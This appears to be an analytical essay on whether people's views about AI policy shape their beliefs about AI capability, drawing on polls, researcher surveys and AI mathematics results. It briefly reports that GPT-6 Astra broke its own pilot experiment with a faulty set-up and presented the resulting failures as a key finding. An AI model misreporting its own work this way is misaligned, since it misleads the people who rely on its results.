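# How policy preferences shape what people believe about AI capabilities

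## What counts as a belief about AI capability, and how policy views could affect it

People who disagree about how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence (AI) often also disagree about what current systems can do, how soon they will do more, and whether large language models reason at all. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A capability belief is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date. A policy preference is a view about what governments, companies or unions should do about AI.

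A belief about AI capability doesn't logically commit a person to a particular policy. Someone who thinks AI is weak can want strict rules because weak systems make mistakes in hospitals and courts, while someone who thinks it is powerful can want few rules because powerful systems might speed up medicine. In practice, though, policy views and capability beliefs may be correlated. Suppose one person wants stricter regulation of AI, another wants developers to release open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and a translator fears for her job. If knowing this helps predict whether each of them thinks that models reason, their policy views may have influenced that belief. But the same pattern can arise in other ways, such as when the three people mean different things by "reason".

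### Four kinds of claim about one proof

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the proof's length at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Within a week Anthropic had used its model Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

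People make at least four kinds of claim about an event like this, and they switch between them when they argue. Some claims are about measured performance, meaning that a particular system did a particular task under known conditions. "The models produced a proof that Lean accepts" is such a claim, and so is any benchmark score. Other claims explain the performance, such as "it reasons" or "it only predicts words." Two people who accept every test result can still disagree about these explanations.

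Forecasts become outdated fastest. Aaronson recalls a dinner at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he learned of the proof the next morning. The last kind of belief is a judgment of benefit or harm, such as whether it is good for mathematics that machines now prove theorems faster than people can absorb them.

Forecasts and claims about measured performance are plainly beliefs about capability. Judgments of harm are closely tied to policy views, because people who think AI is harmful usually want to restrict it. A pollster who counts "AI is dangerous rubbish" as a capability belief is therefore almost guaranteed to find a correlation with policy preferences. Explanations are harder to classify, because "the model reasons" can describe either what the model achieved or what happens inside it.

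### What the proof settles about reasoning

"Reasoning" can mean two things. In the behavioural sense, a system reasons if it solves new problems that take several steps, as measured by its results. In the strong sense, it must solve them by a process that deserves to be called thought or understanding, and results alone may not show whether it does.

To get a Lean certificate, an author states the theorem and writes out the full proof in Lean. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Aaronson noted that, as of November 20, none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had. A checked proof of a problem from 1859 is a clear case of reasoning in the behavioural sense.

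Checking a proof without considering how the writer found it cannot show that the writer thought. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper that evening, and her husband reprinted her messages on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*). She found a "completely new bizarre code" in the proof, unlike the constructions familiar in her field, but also irrelevant citations and earlier work invoked without an explanation of why it applied. People who accept the theorem can still disagree about whether the model thought. Those who believe it did can point to the new construction, which is hard to explain as copying, while sceptics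 can point to the citations, which look like an imitation of scholarly prose.

Aaronson's later title, which used the phrase "stochastic parrots", caused a similar quarrel. The phrase is a dismissive term from 2021 for language models, suggesting that they repeat patterns of words without understanding them. He meant it as a joke, but many people on social media took it seriously and scolded him for belittling systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. The quarrel was about how to explain the systems' performance, which neither side disputed.

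Evidence about the process would have to come from inside the model. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, use logical inference as a working definition of "reasoning" but also call it an underdefined construct. They say interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms that produce a model's output, might show whether the model takes correct reasoning steps or relies on shallow shortcuts. This assumes that researchers know the correct steps, which is doubtful for proofs that hardly any human has yet understood.

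How much the strong sense matters depends on the decision. A model that can break into a computer is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing, and a law about such models does not have to settle whether they think. But beliefs about how models work do affect forecasts. Someone who believes that models only recombine familiar patterns will expect them to fail on unfamiliar problems, and may be wrong.

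### How capable models are in December 2026

Mathematics is the clearest strength, and the Riemann hypothesis is one result among many. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that theorists had worked on since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that many of his colleagues had been extremely confident it was 2.

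AI models have done worse at ordinary office research. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models eleven tasks based on its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece.

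In one of their cases, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set the models' text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In general, the systems did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, including newer versions, and none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

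Ease of checking partly explains why models are strong in some areas and weak in others. A mathematician with Lean can reject a wrong step at once, and a model can try again, but nobody has a comparable checker for a well-designed experiment or a readable chart. Models can also fall short when results are easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The goal was measurable and the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts reached only 15% of the human method's gains.

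The belief that models cannot solve problems that have defeated human experts is out of date. The belief that no current model can take over a researcher's job unsupervised is defensible. Many beliefs fall between these two, and some were true when people formed them. For example, the Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at a quality that a paying client would accept. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and the figure later rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An outdated belief is poor evidence of bias by itself, because someone who still quotes 2.5% may have a motive, or may have read about the index once and not looked again.

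### Motivated reasoning and Bayesian updating

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that serves a desired conclusion, not only accuracy. The standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

People generally think harder when their goal is to be accurate. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda cites, participants who expected to justify their verdicts to others relied less on the evidence they saw first, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify them. Thinking harder does not always help, however. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant details than other participants were.

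In Kunda's account, people with directional goals, who want to reach a particular conclusion, try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and may combine these into new theories. Students who want to believe they will do well, for example, recall more of their successes than their failures. Because what they recall is true, they feel objective and don't notice that they would have recalled something else if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda writes that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits", so they give up a conclusion if they cannot build a decent case for it.

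That limit matters for AI because some claims are easier to defend than others. As of December 2026, it is hard to argue credibly that models cannot prove new theorems, but easy to argue that they do not really understand the theorems, or that progress will or will not stall in 2028. If Kunda is right, policy preferences should have the most room to influence explanations and forecasts, and the least room to influence claims about measured performance. Because AI's record is mixed, people can also support opposing views by recalling different true examples, such as the Riemann hypothesis or the botched pilot experiment.

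Kunda also records the main objection to this line of research. Critics in the 1970s argued that in every supposed case of motivated reasoning, people reached self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions were more plausible given what they already believed. The modern form of the objection appeals to Bayesian updating, which means revising a prior belief in proportion to how strongly new evidence favours it.

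Two people can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree, even if their preferences play no part. In an invented example, Anna puts the chance that models can do a certain kind of research at 90%, and Ben puts it at 10%. Both read a test result that is four times as likely if models can do the research as if they cannot, so each should multiply their prior odds by four. Anna's odds go from 9 to 1 up to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Ben's go from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, about 31%. They still disagree about whether models can probably do the research. If Ben also distrusts the company that ran the test, he should multiply by less than four, and his estimate will rise less. To find bias, an experimenter therefore has to hold people's prior beliefs fixed and vary only what they would like to be true.

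### Four links that produce the same correlation

If a survey finds a correlation between policy preferences and beliefs about whether models reason, at least four links could explain it.

| Link | What it might look like | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The preference shapes the belief | A man who dislikes regulation doubts that models can do anything dangerous, since the danger would call for regulation (solution aversion) | Offer a remedy he likes, and his capability belief moves |
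| The belief shapes the preference | A woman learns that a model has broken into a web browser, and comes to want controls | Show people new evidence of capability, and their policy preferences move |
| A third factor shapes both | Distrust of technology companies leads a person to doubt their test results and to want them regulated | Change the distrust, and both views move; change one view alone, and the other stays put |
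| The answer does not report a belief | Someone who resents AI companies tells a pollster that chatbots are useless, but relies on one at work | Pay for correct answers, and the correlation shrinks |

More than one of these can operate in the same person. Believing that models are dangerous may lead someone to join a campaign for regulation, and being in the campaign may then make her slower to accept evidence that a danger was overstated. A survey taken once cannot show whether the belief or the policy view came first.

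The same policy preference can favour opposite beliefs about AI capability, so the direction of a correlation between the two does not show whether motivated reasoning is involved. Supporters of strict regulation have a reason to rate AI as highly capable, since powerful systems seem to need more control, and a reason to rate it as less capable, since unreliable products seem to need control too. Opponents can rate its capability high to emphasise the benefits or low to make the risks look remote. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers must first specify which conclusion a given group would want, ideally before seeing the data.

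Commercial motives push estimates up. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model can fill out online forms, draft summaries and analyse scientific data. It reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 47% less time per task. These figures may be accurate, but OpenAI is selling the model and chose which results to present. In Epoch's test, the same model treated a result of its own faulty set-up as a discovery.

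By contrast, a developer that wants to release a model openly and expects restrictions on dangerous systems has a reason to rate its model's dangerous skills low. It could cite some accurate evidence as reassurance. Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model in October 2026 had cybersecurity skills about level with those of the top closed models six to seven months earlier. The developer would be less keen to cite another Epoch test, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of November 11).

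Evaluators have a stake in the results. Hong and colleagues were judging whether AI could do their own jobs and their colleagues' jobs, and few people want the answer to be yes. That is a reason to examine how they graded, but it doesn't make the grades wrong. They applied Epoch's standards for human work, and they dropped one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

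## What the public believes about AI reasoning, by party and view of regulation

Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult U.S. citizens whether AI is "currently able to think and reason better or worse than humans". More people said "worse" (43%) than said "about the same" (21%) and "better" (17%) combined, and 19% did not know. The margin of error for the whole sample is plus or minus 3.5 points.

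Republicans split almost evenly, with 43% answering "worse" and 42% answering "about the same" or "better". YouGov (2026) gives no percentages for Democrats or independents, but reports that "worse" outnumbered the other two answers combined in both groups. Republicans said "worse" as often as the whole sample did, so about 43% of everyone else must have said it too. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, roughly 36% of everyone else rated AI as equal or better, and about 21% did not know, compared with 15% of Republicans. Republicans would then be about six points more likely to rate AI as equal or better, because more of them gave an opinion. In groups of a few hundred people, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

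Age made a bigger difference. Among adults under 45, 48% rated AI's thinking and reasoning as equal to or better than humans', compared with 31% of those aged 45 and over.

Answers looked more favourable to AI in July. When YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens between the 16th and 20th how AI's ability to think compares with the average person's, 33% said it was better, 25% about the same and 29% worse. On questions that require complex reasoning, 33% rated AI better than humans and 28% rated it worse. Respondents rated AI highest on factual questions (44% better, 18% worse) and lowest on creative ones (25% better, 37% worse).

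The poll questions changed between May and July, so the drop of about 15 points in the share who said AI reasons worse doesn't establish that Americans changed their minds in those seven weeks. In May people compared AI with "humans", which may bring to mind humanity at its best. In July they compared it with the average person or judged it on a particular kind of question. The choice of comparison greatly affects the answers. In the same July poll, people who said AI thinks better than the average toddler outnumbered those who said it thinks worse by 45 points, but for the average college professor the margin was one point.

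Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does certain tasks better or worse than people. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "worse" fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their answer now think AI does about as well as people. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. So the public as a whole now rates AI as more capable but doesn't like it more. Among adults under 30, the share who see more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%.

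### What people think a chatbot is doing

People's ratings of AI's reasoning are hard to interpret without knowing how they think a chatbot works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system does when it responds to a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed their data and found that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, which is the answer Mishra counts as correct.

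Regular users of AI did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. People were somewhat better informed about how models learn: 39% knew that models learn to write from huge amounts of text, though a third thought programmers had written down the rules.

Someone who pictures AI as a database could rate it above humans because a database holds more facts than any person, or below them because looking something up isn't thinking. Neither rating has much to do with whether AI can solve a new problem in several steps, which is reasoning in the behavioural sense. Knowing that a model actually chooses one word after another doesn't settle whether it can reason either, because a model that writes a valid proof does so the same way.

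People also seem to distinguish AI's performance from its inner life. In the May–June poll, 83% agreed with a statement, adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, that AI feels neither joy nor pain and has no knowledge "from within" of things like love and friendship. In the same sample, 38% rated AI's thinking and reasoning as equal to or better than that of humans. At least 21% of the sample (38 plus 83, minus 100) must therefore have held both views, which is more than half of those who gave AI a high rating. The two views are compatible, and the distinction is close to the one between reasoning in the behavioural sense and reasoning in the strong sense, although the pope's statement is mostly about feeling and experience.

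Opinion is less lopsided on whether AI assistants have intentions. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% of 353 adults surveyed in September 2025 said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, and 37% said it probably or definitely has them. The margin of error is nearly seven points because the sample is small.

### Does AI think better than Donald Trump?

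YouGov's July poll also asked Americans to compare AI with named public figures, and 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, while 19% said it thinks worse. The figures for Joe Biden were almost the same, at 51% and 17%, and those for Barack Obama were closer, at 37% and 27%. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only person on the list whom more people rated above AI than below it.

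Many of these answers depended on party. For most of the figures, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better, but Democrats were more likely to say so for Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk. Respondents also put AI ahead of Democrats in general by 13 points and ahead of Republicans by 15, but ahead of the average person by only 4. These numbers are hard to reconcile as measurements of AI, because most Americans belong to or lean towards one of the two parties, and independents would have to think much better than partisans to raise the average that far. YouGov attributes the gap to people marking down the other party more than they marked up their own.

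Pollsters call this an expressive answer, which someone gives to show loyalty or dislike rather than to report a belief. A Democrat who says that AI outthinks Trump may only be telling the pollster what she thinks of Trump. But she may also sincerely believe that Trump reasons worse than AI, and the poll cannot distinguish the two cases. Paying people for correct answers would not help, because nobody can look up whether AI thinks better than a president.

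The broader question has a milder form of the same problem. Anyone who compares AI with humans is rating humans too, so a person with a low opinion of humanity will rate AI more favorably by comparison. But humans as a group don't belong to a party, which may be one reason the party gap on the May–June question was so small. People who resent AI companies could still give expressive answers to it.

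### Which party wants more regulation

Democrats and Republicans differ much more over what the government has done about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults conducted between June 16 and July 19, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans said the government's efforts to regulate AI so far were "too little", rather than "too much" or "about the right amount".

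Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much. Republicans were more likely to think it had done about the right amount (31%, compared with 12% of Democrats). The gap between the parties was similar in February and March, when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little".

In 2026, though, the government's record is that of a Republican administration, and some Democrats may have been judging Trump when they answered. The gap between the parties also varies with the question. In a March Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In the May–June YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI is advancing too quickly. The parties differed more on how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov's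 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

The party gap on AI policy runs from 24 points in one direction to 5 in the other, depending on whether people judge the risks, the pace, the government's record or the general idea of regulation. Most Americans in both parties are uneasy about the pace, and an Associated Press–NORC poll in October again found 64% saying that AI is developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

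### Whether the United States or China leads

Republicans and Democrats also differ on the more factual question of whether the United States or China is more advanced in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 12% chose the United States, 36% chose China, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Republicans and Republican leaners were more likely than Democrats and Democratic leaners to put the United States ahead (17% against 9%) and less likely to put China ahead (30% against 43%).

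Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to say that American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (54% against 34%). Similarly, men are more likely than women to call American leadership important (50% against 36%) and to think that the country has it (18% against 7%). Both patterns could arise because people believe what they would like to be true. However, someone who wants the United States to race ahead also has a reason to say that China is winning, since a country that is behind has to hurry. Confidence in one's own country, or in a president of one's own party, could also make people more likely to say that the United States leads, even if they had no view about AI.

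More people in each party named China as "more advanced" than named the United States. They were probably wrong, since the two models at the top of Epoch's index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both come from American companies. "More advanced" could also refer to things other than the best model, such as robots or factories. Still, the mistake the parties seem to share is larger than the difference between them.

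### Party gaps beside gaps by age and use

| Belief or preference | By party | By age | By use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI thinks and reasons as well as humans or better (YouGov, May–June) | Republicans 42%, everyone else about 36% | Under 45: 48%; 45 and over: 31% | – |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | 18–29: 74%; 30–49: 64%; 50–64: 67%; 65 and over: 70% | Never in the past month: 71%; many times or almost daily: 63% |
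| The United States is ahead of China in AI (Pew Research Center, June) | Republicans 17%, Democrats 9% | – | Chatbot users 16%, non-users 9% |

Americans' beliefs about AI reasoning differ mainly by age, and their views of regulation differ mainly by party. The share answering "too little" on regulation is highest among the youngest adults, lowest among those in their thirties and forties, and in between among older adults. This irregular pattern suggests that neither strongly shapes the other, since age groups 17 points apart on reasoning should otherwise differ over regulation in some regular way.

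Whether people are grouped by party or by how much they use AI, the groups that rate its reasoning lower tend to want more regulation. Democrats appear to rate AI's reasoning a little lower than Republicans do and are more in favor of regulation. In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say it beats humans at complex reasoning, and in the Annenberg survey frequent users were somewhat less likely to say there is "too little" regulation. The differences by use do not simply reflect party, however. YouGov reports that Republicans use AI more than Democrats, but in the Annenberg survey 34% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats had used it many times or almost every day in the past month.

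Frequent users are not opposed to regulation either. They are more satisfied than non-users with what the government has done. Among frequent users, 29% said it has done about the right amount, compared with 15% of non-users. Non-users were more likely to say it has done too little, and also more likely to say it has done too much. These figures don't show whether using AI changes people's views or whether people with certain views are more likely to use it.

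### Why group averages cannot show the link

Even if Democrats rate AI's reasoning lower than Republicans do and want more regulation, Democrats who rate it low may be no more likely to want regulation than Democrats who rate it high. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring a pattern among individuals from a difference between groups the ecological fallacy.

Party averages don't show whether Democrats who want more regulation rate AI's reasoning higher or lower than other Democrats do. In a hypothetical group of 100 Democrats, 80 say that the government has done too little, as in the Annenberg survey, and 36 think AI reasons as well as humans or better, which is roughly the figure for non-Republicans in the YouGov poll. If all 36 are among the 80 who want more regulation, 45% of those 80 rate AI highly and none of the other 20 do. If the 36 instead include all of the other 20, only 16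 of the 80 who want more regulation, or 20%, rate AI highly. The party averages would also be the same if the two answers were unrelated, with 36% of each group rating AI highly.

With separate polls, nobody can tell which of these cases is true, because different people answered the question about reasoning and the question about regulation. Larger samples would make the averages more precise but would not solve this problem.

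YouGov's May–June poll comes closer, because it asked the same 1,604 people about AI's reasoning and, immediately afterwards, whether AI is advancing "too quickly or too slowly". In its article, YouGov breaks down both answers by party and age but doesn't report how people who chose "too quickly" rated AI's reasoning. Overall, 65% said "too quickly" and 43% said "worse" on reasoning, so anywhere from 8% to 43% of the sample could have said both. People can also think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting a law about it.

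No published survey appears to compare the same people's beliefs about AI reasoning with their views on regulation. Searchlight has made its full dataset public, according to Mishra, so anyone could compare attitudes to AI between people who think a chatbot looks up answers and people who think it predicts words. But that survey question was about how chatbots work rather than whether they reason, and the answers date from August 2025.

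The Annenberg survey is better designed to show which view changes first, because 1,241 people took part in both the spring and summer waves. It has no question about reasoning, so adding one would be an inexpensive improvement. The new question should be about something definite. For example, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked on November 21, 2026, about problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" solve. The question was in the future tense, though AI had already solved such problems. A present-tense version would have a correct answer, so researchers could pay people for correct answers and see how much of any party gap remained.

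## What researchers believe about AI reasoning, and which goals go with it

Policy views might influence beliefs about AI's capabilities mainly among people who know little about the technology. Specialists have read the research and used the systems, so they should be less prone to wishful thinking. But their careers, grants and reputations also depend more on what AI turns out to do.

### Understanding and regulation in 2022

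*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, about both language models and regulation. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. 480 people completed it, and the paper analyses the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years, about 5% of those eligible. Most worked at universities (73%), and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

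One question was whether "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed, and 67% agreed about a model that also learned from images or other data. The paper's abstract shortens the question to "whether language models understand language", but the question was about what a model could do, so someone could agree while thinking that the models of 2022 understood nothing. The authors left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should use it, so some of the disagreement was probably about what the word means.

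People who agreed were more likely to think recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They were also less likely to think the field focused too much on making models bigger (−0.35).

The link with regulation was weaker, if there was one. In the survey, 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and 74% agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field. Neither view appears with the question about understanding among the 20 strongest correlations reported between different parts of the survey. The weakest of those is 0.28, so a modest link is still possible, but it can't be much stronger than that in either direction.

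Researchers who thought companies had too much influence also tended to think that the field focused too much on scale (0.43). Someone who resents the companies that build huge models has a motive to doubt that scale leads to understanding, but people who doubt it for good reasons will also think that those companies are steering the field the wrong way.

Men were more likely than women to agree that a text-only model could understand language (58% vs. 37%), and people in the United States were more likely to agree than people in Europe (61% vs. 31%). All the respondents were published specialists, so differences in expertise probably don't explain these gaps, but the groups may have worked in different subfields or meant different things by "understand".

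Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict their peers' answers. The average prediction for the question about understanding was 49%, which was almost exactly right. But respondents expected 47% to agree that scaled-up versions of existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, and only 17% did. People who called themselves completely confident missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for the slightly confident.

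Experts, too, can give expressive answers. A researcher who wrongly believes that half her colleagues expect scale to solve everything may disagree more firmly than she otherwise would, to show where she stands. The paper suggests that something like this may be happening, and describes the answers as lying "between objective beliefs and signaling behavior".

### Builders and critics

Højer and colleagues surveyed a broader group between November 2024 and January 2025, including neuroscientists, linguists and cognitive scientists. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and their own networks, and 303 people completed the survey, most of them academics. 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, and 31% strongly disagreed. When asked to pick intelligent entities from a list, more respondents chose ants than chatbots, and more chose chatbots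 than amoebas. 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be intelligent.

Most respondents (83%) considered reasoning relevant to intelligence, and 59% said that current systems lacked it. They answered nearly two years before the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson described, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers now think about reasoning in the behavioural sense. The 41% who did not mark reasoning as lacking cannot be counted as believing that AI reasons, because many people seem to have left boxes empty. In the same list, 47% did not mark a physical body as something that systems like ChatGPT lack.

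Respondents also reported their research goals and could choose several. Adding to scientific knowledge was the most popular, at 72.5%. About 48 people (16.2%) wanted to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence, and they were more likely than the rest to consider current systems intelligent. The association, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.208 for current systems and 0.216 for future ones.

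If the whole association came from a difference between agreeing and disagreeing that current systems are intelligent, about half of the would-be builders would agree, compared with about a quarter of everyone else. The real gap may be smaller, because the statistic also reflects differences between "disagree" and "strongly disagree".

By contrast, researchers who document or criticise technology's effects on society, 21.8% of the sample, were more likely to strongly disagree that current systems are intelligent. This association (0.248) was slightly larger than the one for builders. If wishful thinking might explain the builders' answers, it might also explain the critics', since a scholar who has spent years arguing that the industry oversells its products would find it awkward if they worked.

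### Wishful belief, choice of career or different definitions

Wanting to build an intelligent machine could make researchers quicker to see intelligence in existing machines. But beliefs could just as plausibly shape goals, because students who think language models will lead to intelligence will want to work on them, and those who don't will choose something else. Goals and beliefs would then be correlated even if everyone judged the evidence fairly.

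Different definitions of intelligence could also help explain why people's goals and beliefs are linked. The goal was to create technology that fits "my notion" of intelligence, so someone who thinks intelligence requires consciousness has a reason to reject the goal and to deny that ChatGPT is intelligent. However, Højer and colleagues found no significant differences in the criteria for intelligence chosen by people with different goals. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because two people can both choose "reasoning" and mean different things by it.

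Field of research predicted beliefs more strongly than either goal did, with an association of 0.270. About 86% of computational linguists denied that current systems are intelligent, compared with about 55% of cognitive scientists. Among senior researchers, 77% denied it, compared with only about half of postdocs. Each factor was tested separately, so some of the link between goals and beliefs may come from field or age.

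For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Some interviewees put this down to selection, saying that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies. Others blamed incentives. Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. But a professor said that academics feel they must criticise to show that they know enough, and another academic said that colleagues might deride anyone who raised such ideas as "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed their views to experience, saying that they had watched the systems improve from the inside and had seen earlier arguments for a slowdown fail.

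People who have left the companies offer a rough test of whether incentives are the main reason employees believe what they do. They have inside experience and were presumably once believers, but they no longer depend on the company's success in the same way. If incentives were the main reason, their views should drift towards those of academics. The study included four former employees, whose views were mixed. This is too little evidence to support a conclusion, especially as people may leave because they have stopped believing.

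The sample was also far from random, because the authors invited 182 people and deliberately looked for researchers who had written or thought about AI that improves itself. This is a good way to collect explanations, but the results are a poor guide to how many researchers hold each opinion.

### Wanting AGI later and expecting more from it

An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 AI experts what they believed about advanced AI and when they thought people should build AGI. The options for the second question ran from never to as fast as possible, so it measured a policy preference. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Most of the 1,090 people emailed the survey had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers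 in the sample came through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

The answers fell into two clusters. Experts with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people exaggerate catastrophic risks, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also wanted AGI sooner. Experts with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement about turning AIs off, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8.

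This is the clearest link between a policy preference and beliefs about AI in any of these surveys, but several of the statements are judgments of danger, and people who expect a disaster naturally want to delay it. The five statements that make up the clusters do not include the one closest to a pure capability belief, that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers agreed with it more, averaging 3.57 against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But every average Field gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

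If that difference is real, a preference for caution can go with opposite beliefs about capability. Safety researchers mostly want AGI "eventually, but not soon", and they expect a lot from current methods. The critics of technology in the survey by Højer and colleagues see little intelligence in current systems, and many of them presumably want restraint too. If preferences produce these beliefs, they do so through the argument each group makes for restraint, since the safety researchers' argument depends on AI becoming powerful and that of the critics of hype depends on it falling short.

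The two clusters also differed in what people had read. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or very well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that people exaggerate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The difference was bigger for "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

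Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about AI safety. In the one part of the survey that could separate cause from effect, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed. The passages were short and only 87 people continued past them, so this is weak evidence against Field's explanation.

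### What experts' arguments disagree about

Surveys record which beliefs go together but not how people get from one to another. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) examines the arguments people make. The researchers used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI's risks, and the premises they gave, from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their output and made the final decision.

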